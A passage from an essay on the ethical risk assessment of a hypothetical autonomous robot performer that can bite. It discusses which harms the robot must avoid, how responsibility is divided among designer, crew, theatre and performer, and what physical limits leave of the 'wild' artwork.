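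A log also improves the next risk assessment. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes ethical risk assessment as the reverse of accident investigation, because it looks for the causes of accidents before they happen. If the log shows that the robot has started tugging at the curtain, the designer can add this behaviour to the table before the second evening.

### Which harms the robot must avoid

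The table is usable only if somebody has already decided what counts as harm and whose job it is to prevent it. Hutler and colleagues argue that designers must settle this first, and that even the rule "do no harm" means little until they have set a robot's "sphere of responsibility" and listed the harms that people may suffer within it. Their own list includes emotional harm and loss of dignity as well as injury.

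They use surgery to show that the harms a robot should avoid depend on its role. A surgical robot has to make an incision, but it should avoid nicking an artery. On the hypothetical stage, the robot's role includes pinching the performer's hand, but not the performer's eyelid or any part of a spectator.

Hutler and colleagues also hold that people who use an autonomous robot for a task must reasonably believe that it won't violate the duties they have themselves. By this test, a robot performer shouldn't do anything that a human actor may not do. An actor may pinch a colleague's hand in a scene that both have agreed to, but may not bite someone in the front row. If a robot bit an audience member, its designer couldn't excuse the bite by saying that the robot came up with the action itself.

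Some of the researchers are working on robots that would apply such a catalogue themselves. Cameras would identify objects and people, and software would link each hazard to the people it could hurt. This approach suits a care robot, which works in homes its designers have never seen, better than it suits this robot. The software could protect people only from harms in its catalogue, which is the original problem again, and it might fail to recognise a hand under a blanket. The robot would also have to check each new idea against human rules, which is much of what Granjon wanted to avoid.

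It is better to divide the responsibility among people. The designer is responsible for the force of the bite, the stage crew for lamps and cables, the theatre for the barrier, and the performer for deliberately teasing the robot. Hutler and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk. But once the gripper has closed, the designer is also responsible for opening it again. Hutler and colleagues make the same point about a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient, because the robot then causes the infection and doesn't merely allow it.

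### What is left of the wild robot

After all these changes, the robot is slow, padded and fairly weak. Granjon regards soft materials as a way of building benign, domesticated behaviour into the body of a machine, and by that standard the padding already makes this robot partly tame.

The stop button, barrier and log change little about what the robot does. The limits on its body change the encounter more, because the performer knows that it can't maim them, whereas a coyote could. If the work's aim is to find out how a person gets to know a strange machine, it can still do most of that within these limits. The robot can still stalk, ignore or surprise the performer, and misreading it still hurts. Granjon's metaphor still works too, since a bite that hurts is enough to represent the harmful uses of technology.

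If the aim is to face something that could overpower a person, the limits defeat the purpose of the work. Adjusting the table cannot solve this, because the assessment is meant to exclude the risk of serious, permanent injury. Granjon would have to argue that an artwork justifies that risk, and a performer's consent would not be enough to justify it.

A gentler version is possible. The dancer Silke Grabinger performed a piece with the robot dog Spot, based on Beuys's encounter with the coyote, at the opening weekend of the Venice Art Biennale, according to JKU, the Austrian university that helped produce it.

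For the hypothetical show, a designer could reasonably approve the limited robot with one trained adult on a bare stage. Inviting spectators to join in would require a new assessment, because they would lack the performer's practice and goggles. The performer would need a briefing on the remaining risks, which are mainly bruises, fright and a bad fall. The performer would also need to know that the robot may do something that isn't on the list, and that the limits on its body make serious harm unlikely but not impossible.
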